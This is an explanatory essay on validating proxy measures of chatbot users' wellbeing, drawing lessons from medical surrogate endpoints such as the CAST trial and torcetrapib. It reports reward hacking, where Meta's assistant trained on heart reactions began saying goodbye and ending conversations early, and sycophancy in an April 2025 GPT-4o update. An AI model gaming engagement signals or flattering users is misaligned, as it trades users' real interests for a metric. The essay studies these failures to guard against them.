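# Validating proxy measures of user wellbeing before optimizing AI against them

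## Proxies, outcomes and how chatbots are trained on user feedback

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which companies first train on huge amounts of text and then train further to give the replies people prefer. While people use these products, the companies collect quick signals of how the conversations went, such as mood ratings, satisfaction scores, thumbs-up clicks and minutes spent. Evidence that a user's life went better takes weeks to gather and costs far more, so developers often use the quick signals as a proxy for it, and validating a proxy measure means finding out when that substitution is safe.

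Suppose a company asks users to rate their mood after each conversation. It changes the chatbot, and the average rating rises. Does that justify training the chatbot to raise the rating further?

Hume AI, founded in 2021, set out to build models "optimized for human wellbeing" that learn from signals in a user's voice. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it gives less weight to time spent than to whether users did what they came to do, and that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are also a proxy, and counting them doesn't distinguish people who come back because the product helped them from people who find it hard to stop.

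### The basic terms

The *target outcome* is the result one cares about. In medicine it might be whether a patient has a stroke. For a chatbot it is how well a user's life goes over weeks or longer, as measured by an agreed instrument such as a wellbeing questionnaire given a month later. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines wellbeing by a person's longer-run functioning and life outcomes, such as less regret, steady progress toward goals and better relationships, all of which a pleasant hour can leave unchanged.

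A *proxy* is a measure that is quicker or cheaper to obtain than the target outcome and is used in its place. Blood pressure is a proxy for stroke, and the mood rating is a proxy for wellbeing. In medicine, a proxy that replaces a patient outcome in a trial is called a *surrogate endpoint*. According to *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, published by the US drug regulator, the FDA, blood pressure became a surrogate endpoint because many trials of many different drugs showed that lowering systolic pressure lowers the risk of stroke. Drug makers can now run smaller and faster trials that measure pressure alone. Between 2010 and 2012, the FDA approved 45 percent of new drugs on a surrogate endpoint. The practice is risky, however. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, drugs that calmed irregular heartbeats raised the death rate. A chatbot trial that recorded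 only the mood rating and reported the result as a gain in wellbeing would be using the rating as a surrogate endpoint. On the FDA's scale, the rating would be a "candidate", a measure still under evaluation.

A *randomized trial* assigns people to conditions by chance, so that the groups differ on average only in what they receive. For example, half the volunteers might get a month with a chatbot while the other half do not. An *A/B test* is a randomized trial inside a working product, where software gives some users version A and others version B. Large technology companies run tens of thousands of these tests a year, according to *Use of Patient-Specific Information for Randomization in Clinical Research*, and the closest equivalent in medicine is the pragmatic trial, which randomizes patients within ordinary care. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbot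 A/B tests at Meta in which about 10 percent of traffic goes to a new version and another 10 percent to the current one for seven days.

The *treatment effect* is the average difference an intervention makes to a measure, compared with a control. If systolic pressure falls by 12 points on a drug and by 4 on placebo, the effect is a fall of 8 points. If the average mood rating is 7.1 with the new chatbot and 6.8 with the old one, the effect is 0.3.

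Every change to a chatbot therefore has two relevant treatment effects, one on the proxy and one on the target outcome. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, writes these as τ_S and τ_Y and treats the problem as predicting τ_Y from τ_S. The company with the mood rating has estimated τ_S for a single change but has no estimate of τ_Y.

### How a user signal enters a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chatbots. The company starts with a model trained on general text and tunes it on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning: the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated replies more likely. The *reward* is the number that training pushes the model to increase. User feedback can contribute to this number in two ways.

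One route runs through paid raters. A rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score r such that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen by a rater. A reply that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88 percent chance. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores have meaning, and they show how often raters would choose one reply over another, not how much good a reply does. The scores also depend heavily on what the raters were asked. At Meta, raters ranked replies by how engaging they were.

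The other route uses reactions from the public. Users of a live product usually see one reply, so the data shows whether they reacted to it, not which of two replies they preferred. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's assistant, which users left on about 0.1 percent of messages. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with a heart to 10 percent so that the model had enough of them to learn from, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would receive one.

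For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies, the reward model scored them, and an update moved the chatbot toward the highest-scoring one. A penalty limited how far the chatbot could drift from its starting point. Han and colleagues ran roughly 10,000 of these steps, with separate weighted rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. No users reacted to these replies, so the training pushed the chatbot toward what the reward model predicted they would like, even when those predictions were wrong.

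Finally, the developer chooses among the trained versions. OpenAI gives a promising version to a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Nie and colleagues repeated the whole cycle through 15 versions of Meta's character chatbots, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Seven of those eight increased engagement compared with the version they replaced.

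If the same signal is used as a reward in training and as the measure in the A/B test, the test is a poor check on the training. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up clicks by the wrong means will still do well on a count of them. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days because it flattered users, although it had looked good in its A/B test.

### Measuring, choosing and training

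*Optimization pressure* is how strongly developers select or train a model to raise a given measure. It is lowest when they only measure with a proxy, higher when they use the proxy to choose between model versions, and highest when they train on it. Han and colleagues used one proxy in all three ways, so their paper is a convenient example of increasing pressure.

The researchers first took ten versions of the assistant, none trained directly to earn hearts, and scored their replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. They then compared each version's average score with the change it had produced in how often real users gave hearts. The correlation was 0.95.

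On that evidence, they also recommend using the score to choose releases, by blocking any that would lower it, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. Schultzberg describes a more careful version, in which teams use the proxy to decide whether to release each change, drop it, or run an A/B test because the proxy leaves too much doubt. Choosing among versions this way puts limited optimization pressure on the proxy. If the scores of ten versions follow a bell curve, the best will score about one and a half standard deviations above the average. Because engineers built all ten for reasons other than raising the score, a version that games the measure can be chosen only if it arises by accident.

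Training removes that limit. A run of the size Han and colleagues report involves about 10,000 updates, each building on the last, so a trick that scores slightly higher can spread through the model's behaviour. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts (0, 0.1 and 0.3), and tested each on at least a million user prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
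|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The models trained for hearts therefore started saying goodbye. They asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes ended conversations before the user had finished.

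Hearts went up, as the reward model had predicted, but their connection to the satisfaction they were supposed to indicate weakened. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The correlation of 0.95 could not have revealed the problem, because it linked one count of hearts to another and came from versions that nobody had trained to earn hearts. The paper's evidence for a link to anything longer-lasting is a comparison between users, which measured whether they stayed active rather than their wellbeing. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week.

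A proxy used for selection can still affect training. Nie and colleagues judged predictions of user reactions too easy to exploit as a direct reward, partly because thumbs-up clicks, like hearts, cluster around friendly farewells. They instead ranked candidate replies using two predictions, whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation, and then used the top-ranked replies as training examples. The predictions still influence the model this way, but less directly and less strongly. Anyone who reports that a proxy was used "only for selection" should therefore say whether it was used to select finished models or training data.

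### Why outcomes that arrive weeks later are hard to train on

If proxies are this fragile, the obvious remedy is to train on the target outcome itself. Three things stand in the way.

One problem with measuring wellbeing directly is delay. Meta released its eight post-launch versions between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one every five weeks, and judged each on seven days of use. A wellbeing questionnaire given after a month would produce results when the model was already due for replacement. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem at Spotify, where the outcome of interest was how much people engaged with a recommended podcast over 60 days. Waiting for that outcome slowed learning, but short-term measures reflected it only imperfectly.

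The labels are also sparse. A user who receives 20 replies a day for four weeks has read 560 by the time the questionnaire arrives. They return one number for all 560, or none if they ignore the questionnaire.

It is also hard to tell which of the 560 replies changed that number, if any did. A new job or a bad month of sleep may have mattered more than all of them. Reinforcement learning works by making particular behaviours more likely, and a single late score for a month of conversation provides almost no information about which behaviours those should be. Anderson and colleagues add that this kind of training tends to follow whatever signal is dense and available, so the quick measure tends to be the one optimized even where developers care about the slow one. The training set-up can reinforce this. Meta's holds the earlier conversation fixed and improves only the final reply, which leaves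 no natural place for an outcome that reflects the whole month.

A good proxy eases all three problems. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) shows theoretically that the penalty for learning slowly grows with the sum of the delay and a second quantity when an algorithm uses a suitable proxy, and with their product when it does not. This gain depends on the proxy being informative about the outcome. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on software for checking and correcting proxies, describes four commercial applications in which proxies support about 7,500 experiments a year.

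Zhang and colleagues took a middle course between trusting the proxy and waiting for the outcome. Their model predicts the 60-day outcome from the data available so far, then updates the prediction and its uncertainty each day. In an A/B test it improved on a system without these updates, and Spotify now uses it. But Spotify's outcome is itself engagement, which its servers log automatically every day, and the company could train the model on complete 60-day records for older podcasts. A chatbot developer has no daily log of how its users' lives are going and would have to collect that data.

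Delayed outcomes are much less of a problem for an experiment than for a training run. A randomized trial with a month's follow-up cannot identify which reply helped, but it can show whether people given version B ended the month better off than people given version A. That comparison is enough to check a proxy against the outcome it stands for.

### The order of the work

Validation starts with the outcome, because a proxy can be valid only for a particular outcome. Developers have to define wellbeing, choose an instrument to measure it and decide when to measure it, then check whether the candidate proxies measure anything reliably. Next they need a randomized trial that records both the proxy and the target outcome in the same people. The trial shows the *individual-level association*, the degree to which people who score higher on the proxy also do better on the outcome, and gives a first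 indication of whether one change to the chatbot affects both.

A single trial cannot show whether the proxy will track the outcome for the next change. To test this, researchers use many trials to measure how well a change's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the outcome, a property called *trial-level surrogacy*. Schultzberg proves that a proxy can meet the classic test within every trial yet fail to predict effects across trials, and vice versa, so both steps are needed. Evidence of trial-level surrogacy also applies only to the *intervention class*, the set of comparable changes that supplied it. Training a model to raise the proxy is a different kind of change from the usual prompt edits and model swaps, so it needs its own trial, with users randomly assigned to models trained on the proxy at different strengths. Only after that trial can a company decide whether the mood rating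 is fit for measuring wellbeing, choosing between changes or training models. If the company then stops measuring the target outcome for the changes it releases, it cannot detect when the proxy becomes a worse predictor. The last step is therefore to run repeated *audit experiments*, randomized trials that measure the outcome again.

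## What medicine learned from measures that improved while patients did not

Medicine learned to make these checks after drugs that improved a proxy harmed patients. The best-documented case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began in 1987 to test heart drugs that doctors already prescribed widely.

### Why suppressing extra heartbeats seemed sure to save lives

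After a heart attack, the heart often produces extra beats that start in its lower chambers, the ventricles. Survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. According to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's public registration, 8 to 15 percent of people who recovered from a heart attack died within a year, about half of them suddenly and presumably from a disturbed rhythm. There was also a convincing explanation for the link, because an extra beat can tip the ventricles into fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that pumps no blood and is soon fatal unless treated with an electric shock. Encainide and flecainide, two drugs that reached the US market in the mid-1980s, suppressed the extra beats very effectively.

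Doctors therefore had a strong individual-level association, a mechanism that explained it, and drugs that improved the proxy, but no trial large enough to show whether the drugs prevented deaths.

Some of the evidence doctors did have should have worried them. Beta blockers, an older family of heart drugs, reduced deaths after a heart attack but had little effect on extra beats. In *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias* (James Lind Library, 2015), Hampton recalls losing interest in beta blockers because of this weak effect and turning to lorcainide, a relative of flecainide that suppressed arrhythmias. In a trial that began in 1980, Hampton's team randomized 95 patients to lorcainide or placebo. Serious arrhythmias became less frequent on lorcainide, but 9 of the 48 patients taking it died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The team attributed the deaths to chance because it had designed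 the trial to measure heart rhythms. Several journals rejected the paper, which was not published until 1993.

Experts also agreed less than it seemed. In *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Leefmann (2021) relates the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of a conference that the FDA and drug companies organized to decide whether approval trials had to count deaths. According to Holman, the cardiologist who led the panel had company support, most speakers favoured using suppression of extra heartbeats as a proxy, and the chair prevented critical discussion. The FDA accepted this endpoint, although several of its members acknowledged that suppression did not guarantee a benefit. A chatbot company that validates its own wellbeing proxy has a similar conflict of interest.

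### The trial and its result

The institute first ran a pilot study with 500 patients. It showed that doctors could recruit suitable people and adjust their doses, but it was too small to show any effect on deaths. The full trial enrolled people between six days and two years after a heart attack who had few or no symptoms from their extra beats. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the institute's own description, participants needed at least six extra beats an hour on a portable heart recording. Their hearts also had to pump out no more than 55 percent of the blood in the main chamber with each beat, or no more than 40 percent if the heart attack had happened at least 90 days earlier.

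Before randomization, every patient went through a run-in, a trial period in which doctors openly gave them one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) and adjusted the dose. Patients stayed in only if a drug cut their extra beats by at least 80 percent and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90 percent. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the run-in and 1,727 (75 percent) had passed it (*Preliminary report*, 1989). The investigators then randomly assigned each patient who passed to the drug that had suppressed their extra beats or to a matching placebo, without telling patients or doctors which.

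Every patient in the trial had already shown during the run-in that a drug suppressed their extra beats, so a failure to move the proxy could not explain a bad result. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress went on to have about 40 percent fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than patients whose extra beats were hard to suppress. A doctor who compared the two groups would have concluded that suppression saved lives, but the patients with easily suppressed beats were healthier to begin with. Only the comparison with placebo could separate the effect of the drug from the health of the people who responded to it.

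After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). That is about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The risk of dying was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), so chance was very unlikely to explain the difference. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989, less than two years after enrolment began.

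The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991), covers a slightly larger group of 1,498 patients and divides the deaths by cause.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The drugs thus increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. Fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so a trial that recorded these but not deaths would have missed the harm. The investigators could not explain why the drugs killed people.

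Moricizine had shown no excess of deaths by then, and the trial continued with it alone. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it, and the investigators stopped this part of the trial in August 1991.

*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the trial's first results came out. The FDA had approved the drugs for life-threatening arrhythmias and for milder ones with symptoms, where the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. But doctors also commonly used them to suppress harmless extra beats, and advertisements in medical journals played down the danger that the drugs could themselves cause arrhythmias. Not all 200,000 people resembled the trial's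 patients, so applying its death rates to all of them would not give a reliable national death toll.

### Cholesterol, blood sugar and bone density

Torcetrapib raised high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, the "good" cholesterol associated with fewer heart attacks. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) randomized 15,067 people to take a statin, a standard cholesterol-lowering drug, either alone or with torcetrapib. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL was 72 percent higher than at the start, and low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol, the harmful kind, was 25 percent lower. Both proxies improved, but major cardiovascular events were 25 percent more frequent than on the statin alone, and the death rate was 58 percent higher. The researchers ended the trial early.

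The drug had also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points and disturbed the body's salt balance. That might explain some of the harm, but most of the extra deaths were not cardiovascular. *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoproteins in Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* reports that deaths from other causes doubled from 20 to 40, while cardiovascular deaths rose from 35 to 49. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects alone can't account for the failure, because they would have had to cancel a very large expected benefit as well as cause the extra deaths. Its arithmetic is crude, since it adds percentages from different baselines. It has better evidence in dalcetrapib, a later drug of the same type that raised HDL without raising blood pressure and still failed to reduce cardiovascular deaths.

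The ACCORD trial tested how far doctors should lower a proxy. Higher blood sugar is associated with more heart disease in people with type 2 diabetes. Doctors track blood sugar with HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that carries attached sugar. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (2008) reports that the trial randomly assigned 10,251 patients at high cardiovascular risk to an HbA1c target below 6.0 percent or a standard target of 7.0 to 7.9 percent. Doctors could use any of the usual drugs to reach either target. After a year, typical levels were 6.4 percent in the intensive group and 7.5 percent in the standard group. But 257 people in the intensive group died, against 203 in the standard group, a 22 percent higher death rate, and the investigators ended the intensive strategy after an average of three and a half years. The combined rate of heart attacks,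 strokes and cardiovascular deaths did not differ significantly between the groups.

ACCORD showed the same misleading pattern as CAST. Within the intensive group, patients who reached a low HbA1c died less often than those whose level stayed high, even though assignment to the lower target raised the overall death rate. Intensive treatment also slowed eye damage. In the same patients, the fall in HbA1c therefore correctly predicted a benefit for the eyes but wrongly predicted one for survival.

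People with denser bones break them less often, and fluoride makes bones denser, but in a four-year trial it also made the skeleton more fragile. *Effect of Fluoride Treatment on the Fracture Rate in Postmenopausal Women with Osteoporosis* (Riggs, Hodgson and colleagues, 1990) reports the trial, in which 202 women took calcium and were randomly assigned to take either fluoride or a placebo as well. Bone density in the lower spine rose by 35 percent in the women on fluoride. They had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be chance. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere in the body, compared with 24 in the placebo group.

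### How a proxy separates from the outcome

Thomas Fleming and David DeMets, two American biostatisticians, drew these cases together in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996). Their argument is that correlation with the outcome is too weak a qualification for a surrogate. The ideal surrogate lies on the only causal path from the disease to the outcome, and the treatment acts on the outcome entirely through it. A simple equation shows what can go wrong:

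τ_Y = b × τ_S + d

As before, τ_S and τ_Y are the treatment's effects on the proxy and the target outcome. A one-point change in the proxy changes the outcome by b, and d is the treatment's total effect on the outcome by other routes. Suppose a chatbot raises mood ratings by 0.3 points, and each point of mood adds 2 points to a wellbeing score a month later, for a gain of 0.6 points through mood. If the chatbot also takes up time that users would have spent with friends, and this lowers the score by 1 point, their wellbeing score will be 0.4 points lower than it would have been without the chatbot.

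A proxy can correlate with an outcome without affecting it, so that b is zero, because both share a cause, as grey hair and heart disease both come with age. HDL now looks like such a proxy. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* (Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein, 2021) reports that gene variants that raise HDL and change little else do not protect people from heart disease. Since people inherit such variants more or less at random, this comes close to a natural experiment. Anacetrapib, a relative of torcetrapib, did reduce cardiovascular events, but by about as much as its effect on harmful cholesterol would predict, so raising HDL seems to have added no benefit. One author works for a company developing a drug of this type that is designed to lower LDL, though the genetic evidence doesn't depend on that drug. Similarly, chatbot users may give higher mood ratings because their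 lives are going well, in which case a model that elicits higher ratings leaves their lives unchanged.

In other cases the proxy measures one cause of the disease, but the treatment doesn't affect the other causes. Blood sugar contributes to heart disease, but so do blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, so even a large fall in HbA1c may prevent few heart attacks. Similarly, a chatbot might cheer someone up every evening while their wellbeing over the month still depends mostly on debt and poor sleep.

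The treatment can also affect the outcome in ways that bypass the proxy, which makes d nonzero. Fluoride changed the quality of bone as well as its density. A chatbot that lifts a user's mood by agreeing with everything they say might also encourage them to quit a good job.

These effects can also be beneficial, and a proxy will then miss a treatment that works. Beta blockers saved lives while barely changing the number of extra heartbeats. Similarly, a company that chose chatbots by users' mood ratings could discard a version that persuaded people to see a doctor about a worrying symptom but left them briefly less cheerful.

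The equation also narrows down what happened in the worst cases. If extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have done nothing, and the CAST patients on the drugs would have died at the same rate as those on placebo. They died at more than twice that rate, so the drugs must have caused harm by some other route. Similarly, a useless proxy explains why raising HDL with torcetrapib didn't help, but not why more people died. In both trials, researchers had to count deaths to find the harm, because better measurement of the proxy would not have revealed it.

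### Proxies that earned trust

The surrogates that doctors now rely on most have been tested in randomized trials that also measured patient outcomes. Blood pressure has the longest such record. *Blood pressure lowering for prevention of cardiovascular disease and death* (Ettehad, Emdin and colleagues, 2016) combined 123 trials with more than 600,000 participants. Each 10-point fall in systolic pressure reduced strokes by about 27 percent and deaths by about 13 percent. The trials covered several types of drug that lower pressure by different means, so the benefit is unlikely to have come from a side effect of one of them.

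Even so, the drugs are not interchangeable. In ALLHAT, a large American trial, patients who took doxazosin developed heart failure about twice as often as those on an older diuretic, although their systolic pressure was only two or three points higher. Blood pressure is a good guide to whether a drug will prevent strokes, but a poorer guide to its effect on heart failure.

The causal case for viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, was stronger than for most proxies, because the virus causes the disease and antiretroviral drugs act directly on the virus. *Human Immunodeficiency Virus Type 1 RNA Level and CD4 Count as Prognostic Markers and Surrogate End Points* (HIV Surrogate Marker Collaborative Group, 2000) pooled 16 randomized trials of an early class of antiretrovirals. A tenfold fall in viral load after 24 weeks was associated with a 51 percent lower risk of AIDS or death. The group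 still called viral load an imperfect surrogate, because pairs of treatments with similar differences in viral load sometimes had different effects on patients. The FDA came to accept lasting suppression of the virus as a basis for approving antiretrovirals.

That trust doesn't extend to every treatment for HIV or every marker of it. People with HIV gradually lose CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and patients whose CD4 counts recovered on antiretrovirals tended to do better. In the ESPRIT trial of about 4,100 participants, adding interleukin-2, an immune-signalling protein, to antiretrovirals raised CD4 counts substantially but did not reduce serious infections or deaths. The proxy had worked for drugs that raised the count by suppressing the virus, but interleukin-2 raised it directly, which put it outside the intervention class.

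LDL cholesterol has a similar record. Nurmohamed and colleagues estimate that cardiovascular risk falls by roughly 22 percent for each millimole per litre of LDL removed, and the relationship holds across statins and several newer drugs. Regulators have since relied on LDL reduction to approve new drugs. The FDA approved enlicitide in July 2026 after trials in which it lowered LDL by more than half (Steinzor, *Enlicitide LDL-C Lowering Holds Across Risk Levels Up to 2 Years*, 2026). It had approved inclisiran on the same kind of evidence in 2021, and the drug has now been shown to reduce major cardiovascular events compared with placebo, as predicted (2 Minute Medicine, *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results*, 2026). But torcetrapib also lowered LDL, which shows that a drug can do so without helping patients.

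The drug pelacarsen shows how much those outcome trials matter. It was designed to lower lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle closely related to LDL. Genetic studies had long indicated that Lp(a) causes heart disease, and doctors expected the drug to save lives (Stein, *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly*, 2026). In a seven-year trial across 42 countries, pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78 percent (American Heart Association, *Lp(a) HORIZON trial*, 2026). But it did not significantly reduce heart attacks, strokes and related events among the 8,323 participants, all of whom had cardiovascular disease and high Lp(a) (Campbell, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, 2026).

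The causal evidence for Lp(a) was stronger than it ever was for extra heartbeats. But genetic studies compare people who have had high or low levels since birth, so they are weak evidence of what a few years of treatment will do for people who are already ill. This trial was the first to measure how a drug targeting Lp(a) affects cardiovascular outcomes, so doctors had no earlier treatment effects from which to predict the result.

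On 19 December 2025, the FDA formally accepted bone density as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials, 35 years after the fluoride results showed that it could mislead. According to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), researchers had to show across many randomized trials that a treatment's effect on bone density predicted its effect on fractures. This supports using density to test new drugs that resemble the ones in those trials, but it doesn't make fluoride safe, and it gives little reassurance about a drug that thickens bone in an entirely new way.

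### The argument for surrogates

Refusing surrogates also has drawbacks. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming acknowledge in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that trials of patient outcomes take so many resources that researchers have a strong incentive to look for something quicker. While a trial runs for years, patients go without a drug that may work. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants more and faster clinical trials, adds that an extra year of testing can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars and uses up patent life. Companies therefore tend to avoid diseases in which outcomes take a long time to appear.

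The think tank cites a 2015 study of cancer research in support. The FDA relied on surrogates in 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers and 53 percent for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research money. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner would increase research investment by 7 to 23 percent. Investment is only a proxy for better treatment, but the argument holds wherever the surrogate is sound. Drug companies could test HIV drugs in months, when patients could not wait years, because they could measure the virus.

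The Institute for Progress concedes that many surrogates in use are not sound. It cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published a combined analysis of trials linking effects on the surrogate to effects on patients. Only three of the other 15 showed consistently strong links. The Institute also accepts that a surrogate can work in one disease and fail in a closely related one. For example, the time before a tumour grows predicts survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. It objects that regulators examine new surrogates for a decade or more while old, weak ones stay in use through precedent. It wants better validation as well as wider use of surrogates.

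Proxies save much less time in testing chatbots than in testing drugs. The pelacarsen trial took seven years, whereas a company that judges a new chatbot version on a week of mood ratings instead of a month's follow-up saves about three weeks. Speed is therefore a weaker reason to rely on a proxy when releasing a chatbot than it was when approving HIV drugs.

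## Choosing the outcome and examining the candidate measures

A company has to decide what it means by wellbeing before it can ask whether its mood rating predicts wellbeing. People who agree that a chatbot should improve users' lives can still disagree about which of two chatbots has done so.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

Philosophers use the word wellbeing for whatever is good for a person in itself. Money doesn't qualify because it is only a means to other things (Happier Lives Institute, *The philosophy of wellbeing*, 2025). Theories of wellbeing are usually divided into three families, a division that comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit and is also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. On *hedonist* theories, a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant. On *desire* theories, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On *objective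 list* theories, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* criticizes this division and proposes a broader one, but the three families are enough to show the difficulty for a chatbot company.

Suppose Dana has moved to a new city and wants above all to pass an accountancy exam. With chatbot A, Dana spends the evenings in cheerful conversation, joins a choir at the chatbot's suggestion and makes two friends, but fails the exam. With chatbot B, Dana spends those evenings on tedious practice questions, skips the choir without missing it, and passes.

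A hedonist prefers chatbot A, unless the pleasure of passing the exam makes up for the tedium. A desire theorist prefers chatbot B, because Dana wanted the exam and didn't want the choir. An objective list theorist counts the friends in favour of A, even though Dana never wanted them, and counts the knowledge and the exam pass in favour of B. Which chatbot they prefer depends on how much each item on the list is worth.

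Anderson and colleagues decline to choose between these theories. They rely on the weaker claim that immediate satisfaction is an incomplete guide to what is valuable, which all three theories support. Even a hedonist cares about next month's pleasure as well as tonight's. The weaker claim is enough to criticize training on thumbs-up clicks. But a trial has to quantify the outcome, and every questionnaire reflects some theories more than others.

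### Questionnaires that could serve as the target outcome

| Questionnaire | What it asks | Period | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 Well-Being Index | How often the person felt cheerful, calm, active, rested on waking and interested in daily life | Past two weeks | 0 to 100 |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Agreement with five statements about life as a whole | None stated | 5 to 35 |
| PERMA Profiler | 23 questions, mainly on positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment | Mostly "in general" | 0 to 10 on each part |
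| PHQ-9 and GAD-7 | How often symptoms of depression (PHQ) or anxiety (GAD) bothered the person | Past two weeks | 0 to 27 and 0 to 21 |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, short form | How often the person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated | None stated | 3 to 9 |
| Lubben Social Network Scale, short form | How many relatives and friends the person is in touch with, can confide in and can call on for help | A month, for contact | 0 to 30 |

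The WHO-5 fits a one-month trial well because its questions, asked on day 28, cover days 15 to 28, after everyone has had their chatbot for two weeks. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients*, a report on a trial with people leaving psychiatric hospital, treats a score below 50 as a sign of poor wellbeing and gives a correlation of −0.73 between the WHO-5 and the PHQ-9. The two questionnaires therefore share about half their variation, so the WHO-5 is partly a depression questionnaire scored in reverse. It asks about feelings, energy and sleep, and it would probably rank chatbot A first for Dana.

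The Satisfaction with Life Scale would probably favour chatbot B. A Happier Lives Institute working paper argues that life satisfaction theories are a type of desire theory, concerned with what people want for their lives as a whole. Anderson and colleagues recommend this scale and the PERMA Profiler for evaluating chatbots in studies. But two of the scale's five statements are about the person's whole life so far, and a month with a chatbot can't change the past, so a trial could easily miss a real gain.

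The PERMA Profiler comes closest to an objective list, but its overall score is an average, which can hide opposite changes. If a chatbot raises the accomplishment score by one point and lowers the relationships score by one point, the overall score stays the same, so researchers should report each part separately.

The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 detect illness, so people who have no symptoms can't improve their scores. A user who starts at 1 out of 27 on the PHQ-9 can improve by only one point. The PHQ-9 also includes a question about thoughts of death and self-harm, so a company that uses it needs trained staff ready to respond to the answers.

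The UCLA and Lubben scales are useful together because the first measures loneliness and the second measures social contact. The UCLA questions don't limit companionship to people, so a user who comes to think of the chatbot as a companion can score as less lonely while seeing fewer friends. The Lubben scale would show the loss, because its questions are about relatives and friends. But it was designed for older adults, it changes slowly, and someone with two devoted friends and nobody else gets a low score.

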